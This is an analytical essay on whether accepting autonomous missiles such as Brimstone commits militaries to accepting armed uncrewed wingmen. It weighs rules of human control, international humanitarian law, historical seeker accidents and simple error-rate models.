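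Horowitz gives the example of an autonomous munition programmed to attack a particular class of target, such as landing craft, in a given area. Brimstone does the same against tanks in an indirect attack. Horowitz thought such missiles raised much the same ethical issues as weapons already in use, because a person still launches each one and judges that the attack is necessary. With a platform, however, Horowitz wrote that the machine "begins calculating whether to use force". Someone who agrees with this distinction can accept Brimstone and still object to the wingman, a position the argument from precedent is meant to rule out.

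In the essay, Horowitz tested the three levels against three common worries. The first is controllability. A munition that does one simple thing is fairly predictable, but the risk of surprises grows as the machine does more to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. The second is responsibility. Whoever fires a munition answers for it much as now, but someone who sends out a platform without understanding how it will carry out its mission might not feel, or be, responsible for the result. The third is that being killed by a machine's decision offends human dignity. Horowitz thought munitions added little to this worry, since the link between the person firing and the people hit stays the same, but that platforms needed more thought.

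Horowitz's comparison of Harpy with a cleverer aircraft shows how these worries can conflict, since improving a machine's discrimination can also move more of the decision into the machine. Harpy will dive on a radar whether it stands on a military base or on the roof of a school, so the person launching it has to make sure that the target is lawful. An aircraft able to detect that a radar was on top of a hospital would discriminate better, but it would then be making a targeting judgement that Harpy leaves to people.

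The line between munitions and platforms has exceptions on both sides. Ships' automatic guns are arguably autonomous platforms, and navies have used them for decades without much opposition. Horowitz also thought that a platform confined to a small area in a clear war zone might not be inherently problematic. A cruise missile is a munition, but one that could loiter for days and travel around the world looking for particular people would raise new questions.

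These exceptions suggest that Horowitz's levels are proxies for other things, mainly the time and space a weapon covers and whether the person launching it knows enough about what it will hit. The levels usually track those things well, because people mostly fire munitions at places they know about, while an autonomous platform mostly finds its own opportunities to fire. When a weapon's level doesn't match these factors, Horowitz's reasons favour looking at the launch rather than the airframe. The essay assumes that whoever launches a munition has "presumably sufficient information", and the pilot who fires over the ridge on a second-hand report is already a weaker case than that.

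### The same software in a missile and an aircraft

Suppose that engineers put Brimstone's seeker, software and target library into a small aircraft that can land. A pilot sends the missile into the valley on Monday and the aircraft on Tuesday, with the same search area and the same few seconds in which to search it. If the aircraft finds a tank, it dives into it and explodes. If it finds nothing, it flies home. (Giving the aircraft longer to search would change a good deal more, but that is a separate difference.)

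The machine selects targets the same way whether it is called a missile or an uncrewed aircraft. It compares the same radar echoes with the same library, so if it mistakes a tractor for a personnel carrier under one label, it will do so under the other. The danger to the farmer is the same in both cases.

The ability to land does change what happens when the machine is unsure. A missile that declines to attack destroys itself, so its owner loses it whatever it does. An aircraft that declines is available the next day. Whoever sets the required quality of match can take this into account. Let *p* be the probability that an object is really a tank, and suppose, in invented units, that destroying a tank is worth 10, hitting a civilian vehicle costs 30, and the weapon itself is worth 2. For the missile, attacking is better than declining if

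10*p* > 30(1 − *p*), so *p* > 0.75.

For the aircraft, attacking also uses up something that would otherwise have come home, so attacking is better only if

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 2, so *p* > 0.80.

The recoverable machine should have a slightly higher threshold for attacking. The effect is small with these numbers and grows with the price of the weapon. Designers could act on this reasoning, but it is not known whether Brimstone's did, because nobody has published how its threshold was set.

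An aircraft that lands can also bring back its recordings. Investigators could see what the sensor detected before the aircraft attacked or declined to attack, and correct the library before the next flight. A missile that hits its target destroys this evidence unless it transmitted the data first. Barton reported that MBDA has telemetry missiles for the SPEAR tests, but a Brimstone without a data link leaves only the wreck of whatever it hit. An aircraft that attacks by diving into its target would bring back recordings only from flights on which it attacked nothing, while one that fired a separate missile could also bring back recordings of its attacks.

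So far the comparison somewhat favours the aircraft. People who think the missile is safer usually point to its cost and finality. A commander who fires a missile cannot get it back, which is a reason to ask each time whether the target is worth it. Missiles also run out. A wingman that returns can fly again that afternoon for the cost of fuel and maintenance, and any fault in its target library can carry over to the next sortie.

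The RAF rationed its dual-mode Brimstones over Libya, but the shortage may also have encouraged it to use the radar-only missiles at Sebha, so scarcity does not reliably lead commanders to keep closer human control. The argument also assumes that missiles are expensive and aircraft are cheap to use. Some loitering munitions are cheap, however, and the ministry feared in its 2011 note that complex uncrewed aircraft would come to cost nearly as much as crewed ones. A commander may hesitate longer over risking such an aircraft than over firing a missile.

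A missile is destroyed when it attacks, so it can make at most one wrong attack. But a Tornado could fire twelve at one press of a button, all using the same target library. An uncrewed aircraft carrying four missiles could make at most four wrong attacks on a sortie, and people would have a chance to stop it between shots.

The better argument for distinguishing missiles from uncrewed aircraft is that their attacks become irrevocable at different points. For Brimstone, that point is launch, which is also when the weapon is released. An uncrewed aircraft can take off, cross the ridge and find a tank before anyone has committed it to an attack. The pilot controlling it can then look at the picture and decide whether to fire. An air force loses this advantage if the pilot authorises the wingman in advance to fire at anything that matches the target description.

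Whether an operator can recall a weapon also depends more on its radio link than on its airframe. SPEAR and Brimstone are both missiles, but SPEAR has a link and Brimstone probably does not. Jamming can cut the link to an aircraft as easily as the link to a missile. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, describes Ukrainian weapons that can continue to a target on their own if jamming cuts the connection in the last kilometre. Designers could instead make a wingman fly home when it loses contact. A missile could destroy itself, which is just as safe for the people below if it happens over open ground, but the owner loses the missile each time.

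One difference favours treating aircraft more strictly than missiles. Lundgren and Wood point out that a commander can send missile-armed drones out for reconnaissance only and then switch them to strike mode in flight. A Brimstone is launched only to strike. A rule for wingmen therefore has to cover changes of task after take-off, which a rule for ordinary missiles can mostly ignore.

The argument against distinguishing missiles from uncrewed aircraft is strongest from the viewpoint of the people under attack. According to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Whether the drone was designed to return has no bearing on what was wrong with that attack. It could matter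 for preventing another, because a machine that can return gives its operators more ways to hold fire.

### When a wingman launches a Brimstone

The aircraft in the first thought experiment carried its own warhead. An armed wingman would carry missiles, some of which could search for their own targets. MBDA, for example, has an agreement on fitting SPEAR to the Gambit 6 wingman, but the agreement does not specify who would approve each launch.

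Suppose that a pilot tells a wingman to stop any tanks moving through a district and leaves the rest to it. The wingman has its own camera and carries dual-mode Brimstones. It might attack in any of these ways:

- **It sees a tank and holds a laser on it.** The wingman has chosen the tank, and the missile only steers towards the spot.
- **It sees a column and fires a salvo.** The wingman has chosen the group, and the missiles divide the vehicles among themselves.
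- **It loses sight of some vehicles behind a wood and fires into the area in radar-only mode.** The wingman has chosen where to shoot, and the missile chooses what to hit.

In the laser case, a machine points the laser, whereas laser guidance is normally the clearest sign that a person chose the target. The attack would be autonomous under the American directive because no operator selected the tank, even though the missile does less selecting than in any other mode.

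The attack behind the wood is more troubling. Because Brimstone's radar can't recognise friendly tanks, surrender or nearby civilians, the crew must choose a search area where it expects none of them. If the wingman picks the area, the human judgement that made the missile tolerable passes to another machine. Horowitz's reassurance about munitions doesn't apply here either, because it rested on a person deciding to launch.

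The wingman and the missile could in principle check each other. If the wingman's camera mistakes a tractor for a tank 5 per cent of the time and the missile's radar does so 10 per cent of the time, both will be wrong about the same tractor only 0.5 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.10). This assumes that their errors are independent, and a camera and a radar might well make different mistakes. But the check works only if both examine the same object and the missile can reject it. Behind the wood, the wingman has examined only an area, so the missile may find a vehicle that the camera never saw.

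If the missile and the aircraft are labelled separately, the missile's reviewers might also say that selecting where to attack is the aircraft's job, while the aircraft's reviewers might say that it merely carries a missile that selects for itself. Both could be right about the machine they reviewed. NATO's definition of a weapon system, which Lundgren and Wood quote, avoids this problem because it includes weapons together with their equipment, personnel and means of delivery. The wingman and its Brimstones therefore count as one system. On that view, the British promise about armed autonomous aircraft would cover the pair, if it covers anything, whatever the missile's own status.

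Much depends on what the pilot approves. If the wingman proposes a search area, shows the pilot what it has seen there and waits for permission before each launch, the pilot is doing roughly what a Tornado crew did when it launched a Brimstone, except that the wingman carries the missile. If the pilot approves only the district, the wingman fills in the settings that people have had to supply for every known Brimstone attack.

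## Which rule of human control is at stake

People who say that armed forces have already conceded the principle rarely state which principle they mean. Accepting a missile concedes a rule only if the missile breaks it, and opponents of machine target selection hold several different rules. The table applies six of them to two attacks. In the first, a crew fires a radar-only Brimstone over a ridge at tanks that nobody has seen. In the second, a crew fires a salvo at a column that people have already found and identified, as they probably had at Sebha. No court has ruled on either kind of attack, so the answers are judgements from public evidence.

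| Rule | Does the shot over the ridge comply? | Does the salvo at the column comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses each object | No | No |
| A person judges each attack | Disputed | Yes, if people have checked the column and its surroundings |
| A person limits the type of target, the area and the duration | Yes, if the crew sets tight limits | Yes, on the same condition |
| A person can stop the attack until impact | No, unless the missile has a secret data link | No, with the same exception |
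| An identifiable person answers for the result | Mostly | Mostly |
| No machine decides that a human being dies | Disputed, because a tank has a crew | Disputed, for the same reason |

### A person chooses each object

A person who picks out a particular tank can check what is next to it, and if the supposed tank turns out to be a tractor, it is clear who made the mistake. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wrote in 2012 that a person who verifies targets and starts a lethal attack must have time to deliberate, be well trained and informed, and answer for the decision. Read strictly, this requirement rules out any weapon that finds its target after launch.

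An indirect attack with Brimstone plainly breaks this rule. So does a salvo fired at an identified column, because nobody assigns each missile to a particular vehicle. But armed forces had abandoned the rule long before Brimstone, since nobody individually chose the vehicles hit by a cluster bomb or an artillery barrage.

The argument from precedent succeeds against this rule, but hardly anyone in the current debate would apply it to all weapons. The Red Cross would allow some autonomous attacks on tanks. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and require meaningful human control over the rest, which could still allow a weapon that picks out a vehicle.

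A narrower version of the rule might do better. Under it, a person need not choose each object, but only a person may single one out. A barrage complies because nothing singles out the lorry that a shell happens to hit, whereas Brimstone breaks the rule because the missile itself picks out a target. Anyone who holds this version has to explain why it is worse for a missile to pick a tank than for a shell to hit a lorry by chance, given that the missile is less likely to hit the lorry.

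### Legal duties before an attack

The other rules take much of their content from the law of armed conflict. Its main provisions on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Britain has joined the treaty; the United States has not, but accepts the basic duties as customary law. These duties fall on people. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's December draft, stated that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

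The duty of distinction limits attacks to combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would give a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts tanks and armoured personnel carriers as military objectives by nature, so they nearly always pass the first half of the test. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a target only while they use it, but its radar echo is the same after they return it. Even a tank can fail the second half of the test, because destroying a burned-out hull gives no military advantage, though the missile may still home in on it.

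Distinction also forbids indiscriminate attacks, and two of the ICRC's examples resemble the valley scenario. A commander must not activate an autonomous weapon against troop carriers if civilian vehicles in the area could foreseeably trigger it. A commander also must not activate one without knowing what else might trigger it. So before anyone fires over the ridge, someone has to know whether farmers are working in the valley and whether the seeker might mistake their tractors for personnel carriers. The missile's error rate is secret, but its users need at least a rough idea of it.

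Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This is hard to judge for a tank that nobody has located. As an invented example, suppose the missile might find a tank in any of ten places in the valley, all equally likely. Nine have no civilians, and the tenth is beside a farmhouse where a strike would kill the eight people sheltering inside. The average is 0.8 civilian deaths, which a commander might think acceptable for a tank. But a commander who knew the missile would go to the farmhouse might have to refuse the attack.

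The ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful rules out this kind of averaging, so the crew would have to redraw the search area to leave out the farmhouse. The treaty's phrase "may be expected" doesn't obviously settle the matter. Commanders accept some risk of error with every weapon, but a missile that hit the tank beside the farmhouse would be working as its designers intended, which is a good reason to judge that strike on its own.

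Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They have to verify that targets are military objectives, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable, given both military and humanitarian considerations. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse anyone from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. A crew that can safely watch a tank and hold a laser on it may therefore have to do so, even though the missile could also find it by radar. The case for using radar is stronger if the crew would have to fly over air defences to see the tank.

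### A person judges each attack

Many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hold some form of this rule. The ICRC (2022) asks for limits on autonomous weapons that allow human judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack". In a joint statement at the United Nations in 2022, 70 states stressed that people must exert appropriate control and judgement over the use of weapons. They did so because whether an attack is legal depends on circumstances that somebody has to weigh, such as how much one tank matters on a particular day.

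Whether the shot over the ridge complies depends partly on how much the pilot has to know. If another aircraft has just reported seeing enemy armour and no civilians in the valley, the pilot can judge the attack without knowing which tank the missile will hit. A pilot with only a map and a hunch can't really judge it, and the ICRC would probably call that blind firing.

The answer also depends on what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against an enemy, in offence or defence, but it does not settle whether six missiles fired together make one attack or six. The ICRC counts a separate attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages an object. It says the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can assess its legality after that. On this view, a salvo that hits six vehicles in a column is six attacks, all beginning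 at launch. The crew can still judge them together if it knows enough about the column.

Many states use a larger unit when they measure military advantage. Britain and nine others, including France and Germany, have declared that they measure it against the attack considered as a whole, and the American law of war manual sets out a similar view. This makes sense when the strikes depend on one another. Destroying one radar may achieve little, but destroying a whole network of them could open the way for a large air operation. The ICRC accepts this reasoning for loitering weapons sent against radars as part of a wider attack on an air-defence system.

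The ICRC requires an attack to be a finite event with defined limits, and its strikes must be related, for example by helping to destroy a single composite objective. Additional Protocol I also forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. An attack on a column on a desert road fits these conditions fairly well, but a day's hunt for any tank in a district fits them only if something other than the commander's order connects the tanks.

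If the hunt counted as one attack, a person could comply with the rule by approving it in the morning, while knowing nothing about the tank that the aircraft destroyed that evening. States that add up military advantage across several strikes have not thereby agreed that one judgement is enough for all of them. Even if advantage builds up across strikes, a person who knows what surrounds the first target may not know what is beside the fifth.

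### A person limits type, area and duration

Under this rule, a person need not know which object the weapon will hit, but must restrict the possibilities enough to foresee the range of results. The UN group's December 2025 draft listed target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements among the things users should limit. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

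The ICRC has the most developed proposal. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack people directly. It would allow others under these limits:

- Users may attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- They must limit how long the weapon operates, how much ground it covers and how many strikes it makes.
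- They may use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- People must supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. Where necessary, it must destroy or neutralise itself.

In its August 2026 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the ICRC objected that the group's latest draft no longer contained the restriction to military objectives by nature, and asked the group to restore it.

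An indirect Brimstone attack can meet most of these limits. The crew sets the area and the points where the search starts and stops, and the missile makes at most one strike. Tanks qualify as targets. An attack in an empty desert could meet the condition that no civilians be present, but one in a town or on a road full of refugees could not. No one supervises the missile in flight, though it destroys itself if it finds no target.

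Governments have written a similar set of limits into a treaty before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Britain has joined, exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each can "detect and engage a single target object", has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features and meets a minimum weight. This may be better evidence of a precedent than the purchase of Brimstone, because governments negotiated and published the text. But they were trying to prevent harm over wide areas and from unexploded bomblets. They accepted a small number of submunitions that each attack one object and then stop being dangerous, and did not declare that machines may select targets in general.

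Someone who holds only this rule can accept Brimstone without weakening their position, provided the crew sets sensible limits. They can also accept or reject a wingman depending on how strictly its users limit it.

### A person can stop the attack until impact

Circumstances can change after launch, and a person who can still intervene can stop an attack that has become wrong. A related legal duty requires attackers to call off or suspend an attack, if they can, once they learn that it would hit something that isn't a military objective or cause excessive civilian harm.

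A Brimstone crew in radar-only mode probably can't call off the attack after release, because the missile appears to have no data link. That doesn't make the missile unlawful, since the duty is to do what is feasible, and nobody can recall a bullet or an artillery shell either. But the duty can affect the choice of weapon beforehand. The ICRC says attackers may sometimes have to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that doesn't. If a crew had both SPEAR and Brimstone available and there were civilians near the valley, SPEAR's abort function would be a reason to use it.

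The rule would ban most of what armies fire if it were applied strictly to every weapon, and neither the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) nor the UN group's draft goes that far. The draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Brimstone meets the second alternative. The ICRC prefers human intervention, but for weapons that do not allow it, the ICRC accepts self-destruction or self-neutralisation with a backup.

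This compromise has an old precedent. Durrant-Whyte's example of an early autonomous weapon was a torpedo from 1897, and in 1907 a treaty signed at The Hague banned torpedoes that did not become harmless after missing their mark. Governments did not also require that a sailor be able to call the torpedo back. Brimstone's self-destruct distance serves much the same purpose as the treaty's rule.

Self-destruction is a weaker protection than recall, because it works only if the missile has not found a target. If refugees enter the valley and the missile locks onto a tank beside them, it will not destroy itself. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Most of the familiar examples are defensive guns and interceptors. Radar-only Brimstone is thus unusual among autonomous weapons, and accepting it concedes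 more human control than accepting a ship's gun does.

### An identifiable person answers for the result

Every state in the Geneva talks accepts some version of this rule, at least in words. The December 2025 draft said that responsibility cannot pass to machines and that people remain accountable for their decisions about them. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) went further, arguing that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. If that is right, naming a responsible officer is not enough when the officer had no real influence over what happened.

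The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this worry in the 2007 article "Killer Robots". Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. A truly autonomous weapon would make choices that its programmers and commanders could neither control nor predict, so blaming them would be unfair. Blaming the machine would make no sense, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

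Brimstone is too simple for most of this argument to apply. It compares radar echoes with a library of target signatures and applies rules that people wrote. A pilot who fires it into a valley full of civilian traffic has made a reckless decision and can be held responsible for it, just as someone who shells a village can.

The harder case is a careful pilot whose missile hits a farmer's tractor. Devitt gives the usual conditions for moral responsibility: a person must be free to decide, have the necessary knowledge and ability, and be able to foresee the consequences reasonably well. The pilot meets them if training covered the seeker's errors. But if testers never tried the missile against that kind of tractor, neither the pilot nor the commander could have foreseen the error. Investigators might blame the test programme or find that nobody was at fault. The state can still be answerable,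 but the farmer's family may never learn of anyone who did wrong.

That can happen with ordinary weapons too, for example when a bomb's fin jams. Brimstone makes more mistakes of this kind possible without creating the sort of agent Sparrow feared. Keeping the missile within the rule therefore depends a good deal on testing and on telling pilots what the tests found.

### No machine decides that a human being dies

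Stop Killer Robots and many of its supporters regard this as the central rule. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have power over human life and death, partly because they are not moral beings and cannot die. Sparrow wrote in "Robots and Respect" (2016) that sending a robot to kill may fail to show the respect people owe even to their enemies. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises the Red Cross's ethical view that human control is necessary to safeguard human agency and dignity as well as accountability.

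The objection is mainly that a machine would kill a soldier without any person having first considered that death. It would still apply to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

A tank usually has a crew of three or four, so the meaning of "decides" matters here. The Red Cross offers the narrowest reading. Its proposed treaty wording would prohibit weapons triggered "by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. This wording would not prohibit Brimstone, because the missile's target library describes vehicles. The wording is modelled on landmine law, which bans mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines.

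This line is easy to apply, but the dignity argument doesn't support it well. States banned anti-personnel mines mainly because they killed civilians indiscriminately, and nobody thought a soldier's life was worth less inside a vehicle. The ICRC also argues that machines should not target people because a soldier can surrender or fall wounded within seconds and so become protected. The same can happen to a tank crew, who may then no longer be lawful targets even though the tank is still a military objective.

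On a stricter reading, a machine decides that someone dies whenever it determines which people will be killed. Brimstone then breaks the rule even in an attack on an identified column, because the counting rule and the radar determine whether the crew of the self-propelled gun or the crew of the last tank dies. Anyone who reads the rule this way should also object to the salvo at Sebha, and can do so consistently because the RAF's decision to fire did not bind them.

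Under a middle reading, a person must decide to kill the people in question but need not decide which of them each missile will hit. The crews at Sebha probably made that decision about the vehicles they attacked. The pilot at the ridge decided to kill the crew of whatever tank was in the valley, though nobody had seen that crew. Artillery officers have long made similar decisions when they shell a wood where they believe there are enemy troops. If their decisions respect the enemy enough, the pilot's seems to as well, unless the machine's part in singling out the tank matters in itself. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and the missile's service record is not evidence either way.

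### The British and American formulas

Neither Britain nor the United States has explicitly adopted any of the six rules. US Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN group, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. The judgement concerns how, when, where and why people use the weapon, and doesn't require them to control it by hand.

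A 2022 policy statement from Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Setting a Brimstone's search area and attack mode seems to fit the second option.

Critics object that such formulas permit anything, because a government that wants a weapon can call the level of human judgement appropriate and no outsider can prove it wrong. Devitt similarly complains that "meaningful" in the rival phrase "meaningful human control" is subjective and ambiguous. The British wording looks especially permissive, because a pilot who lets a wingman operate across a whole district for a whole day has still set operating limits.

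Defenders of the formulas can reply that the law has many flexible standards. "Feasible" precautions and "excessive" civilian harm have no numerical thresholds either, yet soldiers are trained in them and tribunals apply them. A fixed rule that suited a missile interceptor, which has seconds to react, would be far too loose for a weapon searching for lorries near a town. The formulas also apply in addition to legal duties and weapons reviews, so they exclude some things, such as launching a weapon without knowing what it might attack.

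The reply is sound but incomplete. Flexible standards become clearer when someone applies them to cases and publishes the reasons, but reviews of weapons like Brimstone are mostly secret, and no public decision states how large a search area is appropriate for it. Until such decisions exist, the formulas don't establish that a wingman is acceptable because the missile is. They require an appropriate level of human involvement for both but don't specify whether that level is the same.

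The UN group tried to fill this gap with a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures such as limits on targets, area and duration. In August, the ICRC urged states to keep that detail. But *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an October article in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21, reports that wording on human control and protection was dropped from the text. According to Løvold, the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" also disappeared from the mandate at the review conference in November, after Russia reportedly objected to it.

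### Command set in advance

Some researchers think the debate should be about command instead of control. A commander may never see a soldier's target, but gives the order, sets the limits and remains responsible. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe meaningful human control as a limiting idea that assumes simple machines and close human management. They start from mission command, in which leaders state their intent, the outcome they want and the risk they will accept, then trust subordinates to work out the rest.

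Devitt applies a similar idea to weapons that act too fast, or over too long a period, for a person to follow. Patients can sign an advance care directive, which records what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Similarly, a commander would prepare an "advance control directive" for a weapon. People would first work with the system in trials and simulations, slowing down fast actions and speeding up slow ones to think through each decision. They would then record what the weapon may do and who is accountable for it.

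A Brimstone's settings are a small directive of this kind, which the missile carries out without further contact. In the earlier *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) imagined an arrow with stabilisers that return it to its programmed path. Nobody controls the arrow in flight, but it still does what the archer intended. A novice who shoots rashly lacks control from the start. By the same reasoning, a pilot who doesn't understand the seeker has less control than one who does, even if both enter identical settings.

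The medical comparison has two weaknesses. Patients accept risks for themselves, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk. And when a patient's condition differs from what they foresaw in their directive, a doctor or relative can interpret the directive, but nobody can do that for a missile without a data link. Mission command has a similar problem. Brimstone can recognise a tank but cannot tell whether the battle has ended, while mission command relies on subordinates who understand why they received an order and can recognise when carrying it out would defeat its purpose.

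Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. It suggests that people may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. Taken literally, that would rule out the shot over the ridge, because nobody would have time to intervene, even with a link.

On a more moderate view, command in advance is acceptable for as long as the commander's information is likely to remain true. A pilot who learns that a valley contains tanks and no civilians can rely on that during the missile's short flight, though not with certainty. The same information would be a poor basis for an attack hours later. Devitt made the general point in earlier work that control over a projectile depends on the time between the decision and its consequences, and on what might change in between.

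## How search time and area separate a missile from a wingman

What a pilot knows about the valley at release becomes more out of date as the weapon searches. Suppose another aircraft has just reported a tank there, driving at 40 km/h. During a 15-second Brimstone flight, the tank can move no more than 170 metres, so it must be within a circle of about 0.09 square kilometres. After two hours it could be 80 km away, and the circle would cover about 20,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Wales. The distance grows in proportion to the time, so the area grows with the square of the time. Hills and rivers would make the real area smaller, but a weapon still looking for that tank would have to search a large area with many other people in it.

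The pilot's knowledge of those people also goes out of date. If civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, one every half hour on average (an invented rate), the chance that none has entered after *t* hours is e^(−2*t*). That is more than 99 per cent after 15 seconds and less than 2 per cent after two hours. A district of ten such valleys would get about forty new vehicles in those two hours.

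The chance that someone has driven into the valley starts to grow when somebody last looks at it, which may be well before release. If the report was five minutes old when the pilot fired, that chance was already 15 per cent. Brimstone's flight adds less than one percentage point, so an old report is a bigger danger than the flight. SPEAR's flight of almost seven minutes over 100 km gives a chance of about 21 per cent if nobody uses the data link to update it. With a wingman that searches for hours, most of the increase comes after the pilot has given the order.

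Some knowledge, such as the location of a bridge, stays accurate for much longer. Gaddafi's forces still held Sebha when the RAF attacked armour near the town in September 2011, so a day-old belief that the armour was theirs would have been correct. A long search of empty desert may therefore be based on more reliable knowledge than a quick shot at a busy road.

### The *Atlantic Conveyor* and the *Jagvivek*

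Seekers have locked on to the wrong object even on short flights. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, the British container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* was carrying helicopters and stores for the force sent to retake the islands. According to the Royal Navy's *Anniversary of Black Tuesday* (2021), two Argentine jets armed with Exocet anti-ship missiles flew towards the British fleet hoping to hit an aircraft carrier, but the missiles locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*. The dispatch in The London Gazette (1982) lists twelve dead, three of them naval ratings and nine Merchant Navy officers and men.

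The government explained the cause the following year in a written answer, Hansard's *HC Deb 25 April 1983 vol 41 cc264-5W*. The Argentine pilots fired at the carrier group, and the British ships responded with measures including chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that confuse a missile's seeker. The missiles failed to acquire a warship and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was "at the edge of their search area".

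It is less clear whether the chaff sent the missiles towards the ship. Tam Dalyell, the MP who asked the question, wanted to know how the missiles had been "deflected" from the carrier HMS *Hermes*, and the minister answered without using that word. *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, a page on the website of another ship in the fleet, HMS *Ambuscade*, says that her chaff "may have diverted" a missile towards the *Atlantic Conveyor*. If so, after the pilots had made their decision, the defenders changed what the seeker would find.

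The pilots wanted to hit a carrier, not the *Atlantic Conveyor*, but she was very probably a lawful target because she was carrying military helicopters to a war. The *Jagvivek*, an Indian merchant ship on her way to Singapore, was plainly not a lawful target.

On 12 December 1988 an American F/A-18 fired an unarmed Harpoon anti-ship missile at a target hulk during an exercise off Hawaii. It hit the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek* instead and killed a crewman. Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988) quoted the US Navy's explanation that the pilot had fired close enough to the *Jagvivek*'s path "for the missile's seeker to guide on it instead of the original target". A Navy spokesman said the pilot had launched from beyond visual range of both ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says*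 (1988).

The Navy said that the ship was in restricted waters, that it had given notice of the exercise four days earlier and that surveying the area before firing was standard practice. The captain said he had followed a course the Navy gave him and that, 40 minutes before the missile struck, the range had told him he was clear. The Navy was still investigating when these reports appeared.

The ship was most likely already close to the line of fire when the Harpoon was launched, and the people running the exercise either did not know or had an out-of-date idea of where she was. The Los Angeles Times gave the missile a nominal range of 65 miles and a speed of 684 mph, so its flight would have lasted less than six minutes. Assuming a speed of 15 knots, the freighter would have covered under 3 km in that time, compared with more than 18 km in 40 minutes.

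Neither accident is strong evidence of how often modern seekers make mistakes, because anti-ship seekers of that period mostly looked for a large radar echo in roughly the right place and could do little to tell a container ship from a carrier. But both accidents show that the result depends heavily on what else is in the search area. In each case only a few ships were within the seeker's reach, and one near the edge was enough to cause the accident.

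### How errors accumulate during a search

A machine that searches for longer usually examines more objects, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that it examines *n* protected objects, meaning things that nobody may lawfully attack, such as tractors and buses. Suppose also that it wrongly accepts each one as a target with probability *q*, independently of the others. It judges one object correctly with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them correctly with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error is therefore

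1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

These numbers are invented, because nobody has published Brimstone's error rate or any wingman's. If *q* is 0.02, a missile that meets one tractor during its few seconds of searching has a 2 per cent chance of accepting it as a target. A wingman with the same software spends two hours over a district and examines 280 civilian vehicles, or one about every 26 seconds. Its chance of accepting at least one of them is about 99.7 per cent. The risk passes 50 per cent at the thirty-fifth vehicle, after a quarter of an hour.

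| Search | Protected objects examined | Chance of error on each | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, a few seconds | 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Wingman, two hours | 280 | 0.02 | 99.7% | 5.6 |
| Same, with a person who catches 95% of errors | 280 | 0.001 | 24% | 0.28 |
| Same, with much better recognition and no person | 280 | 0.0001 | 3% | 0.028 |
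| Wingman confined to a small area | 10 | 0.02 | 18% | 0.2 |
| Small area and a person who catches 95% of errors | 10 | 0.001 | 1% | 0.01 |

The model assumes that every vehicle is equally easy to mistake, that the machine judges each vehicle once, and that it searches for the full two hours without stopping when it finds a tank. It counts wrong acceptances, not all of which would lead to attacks, because a wingman that accepted five or six vehicles could not attack them all with four missiles.

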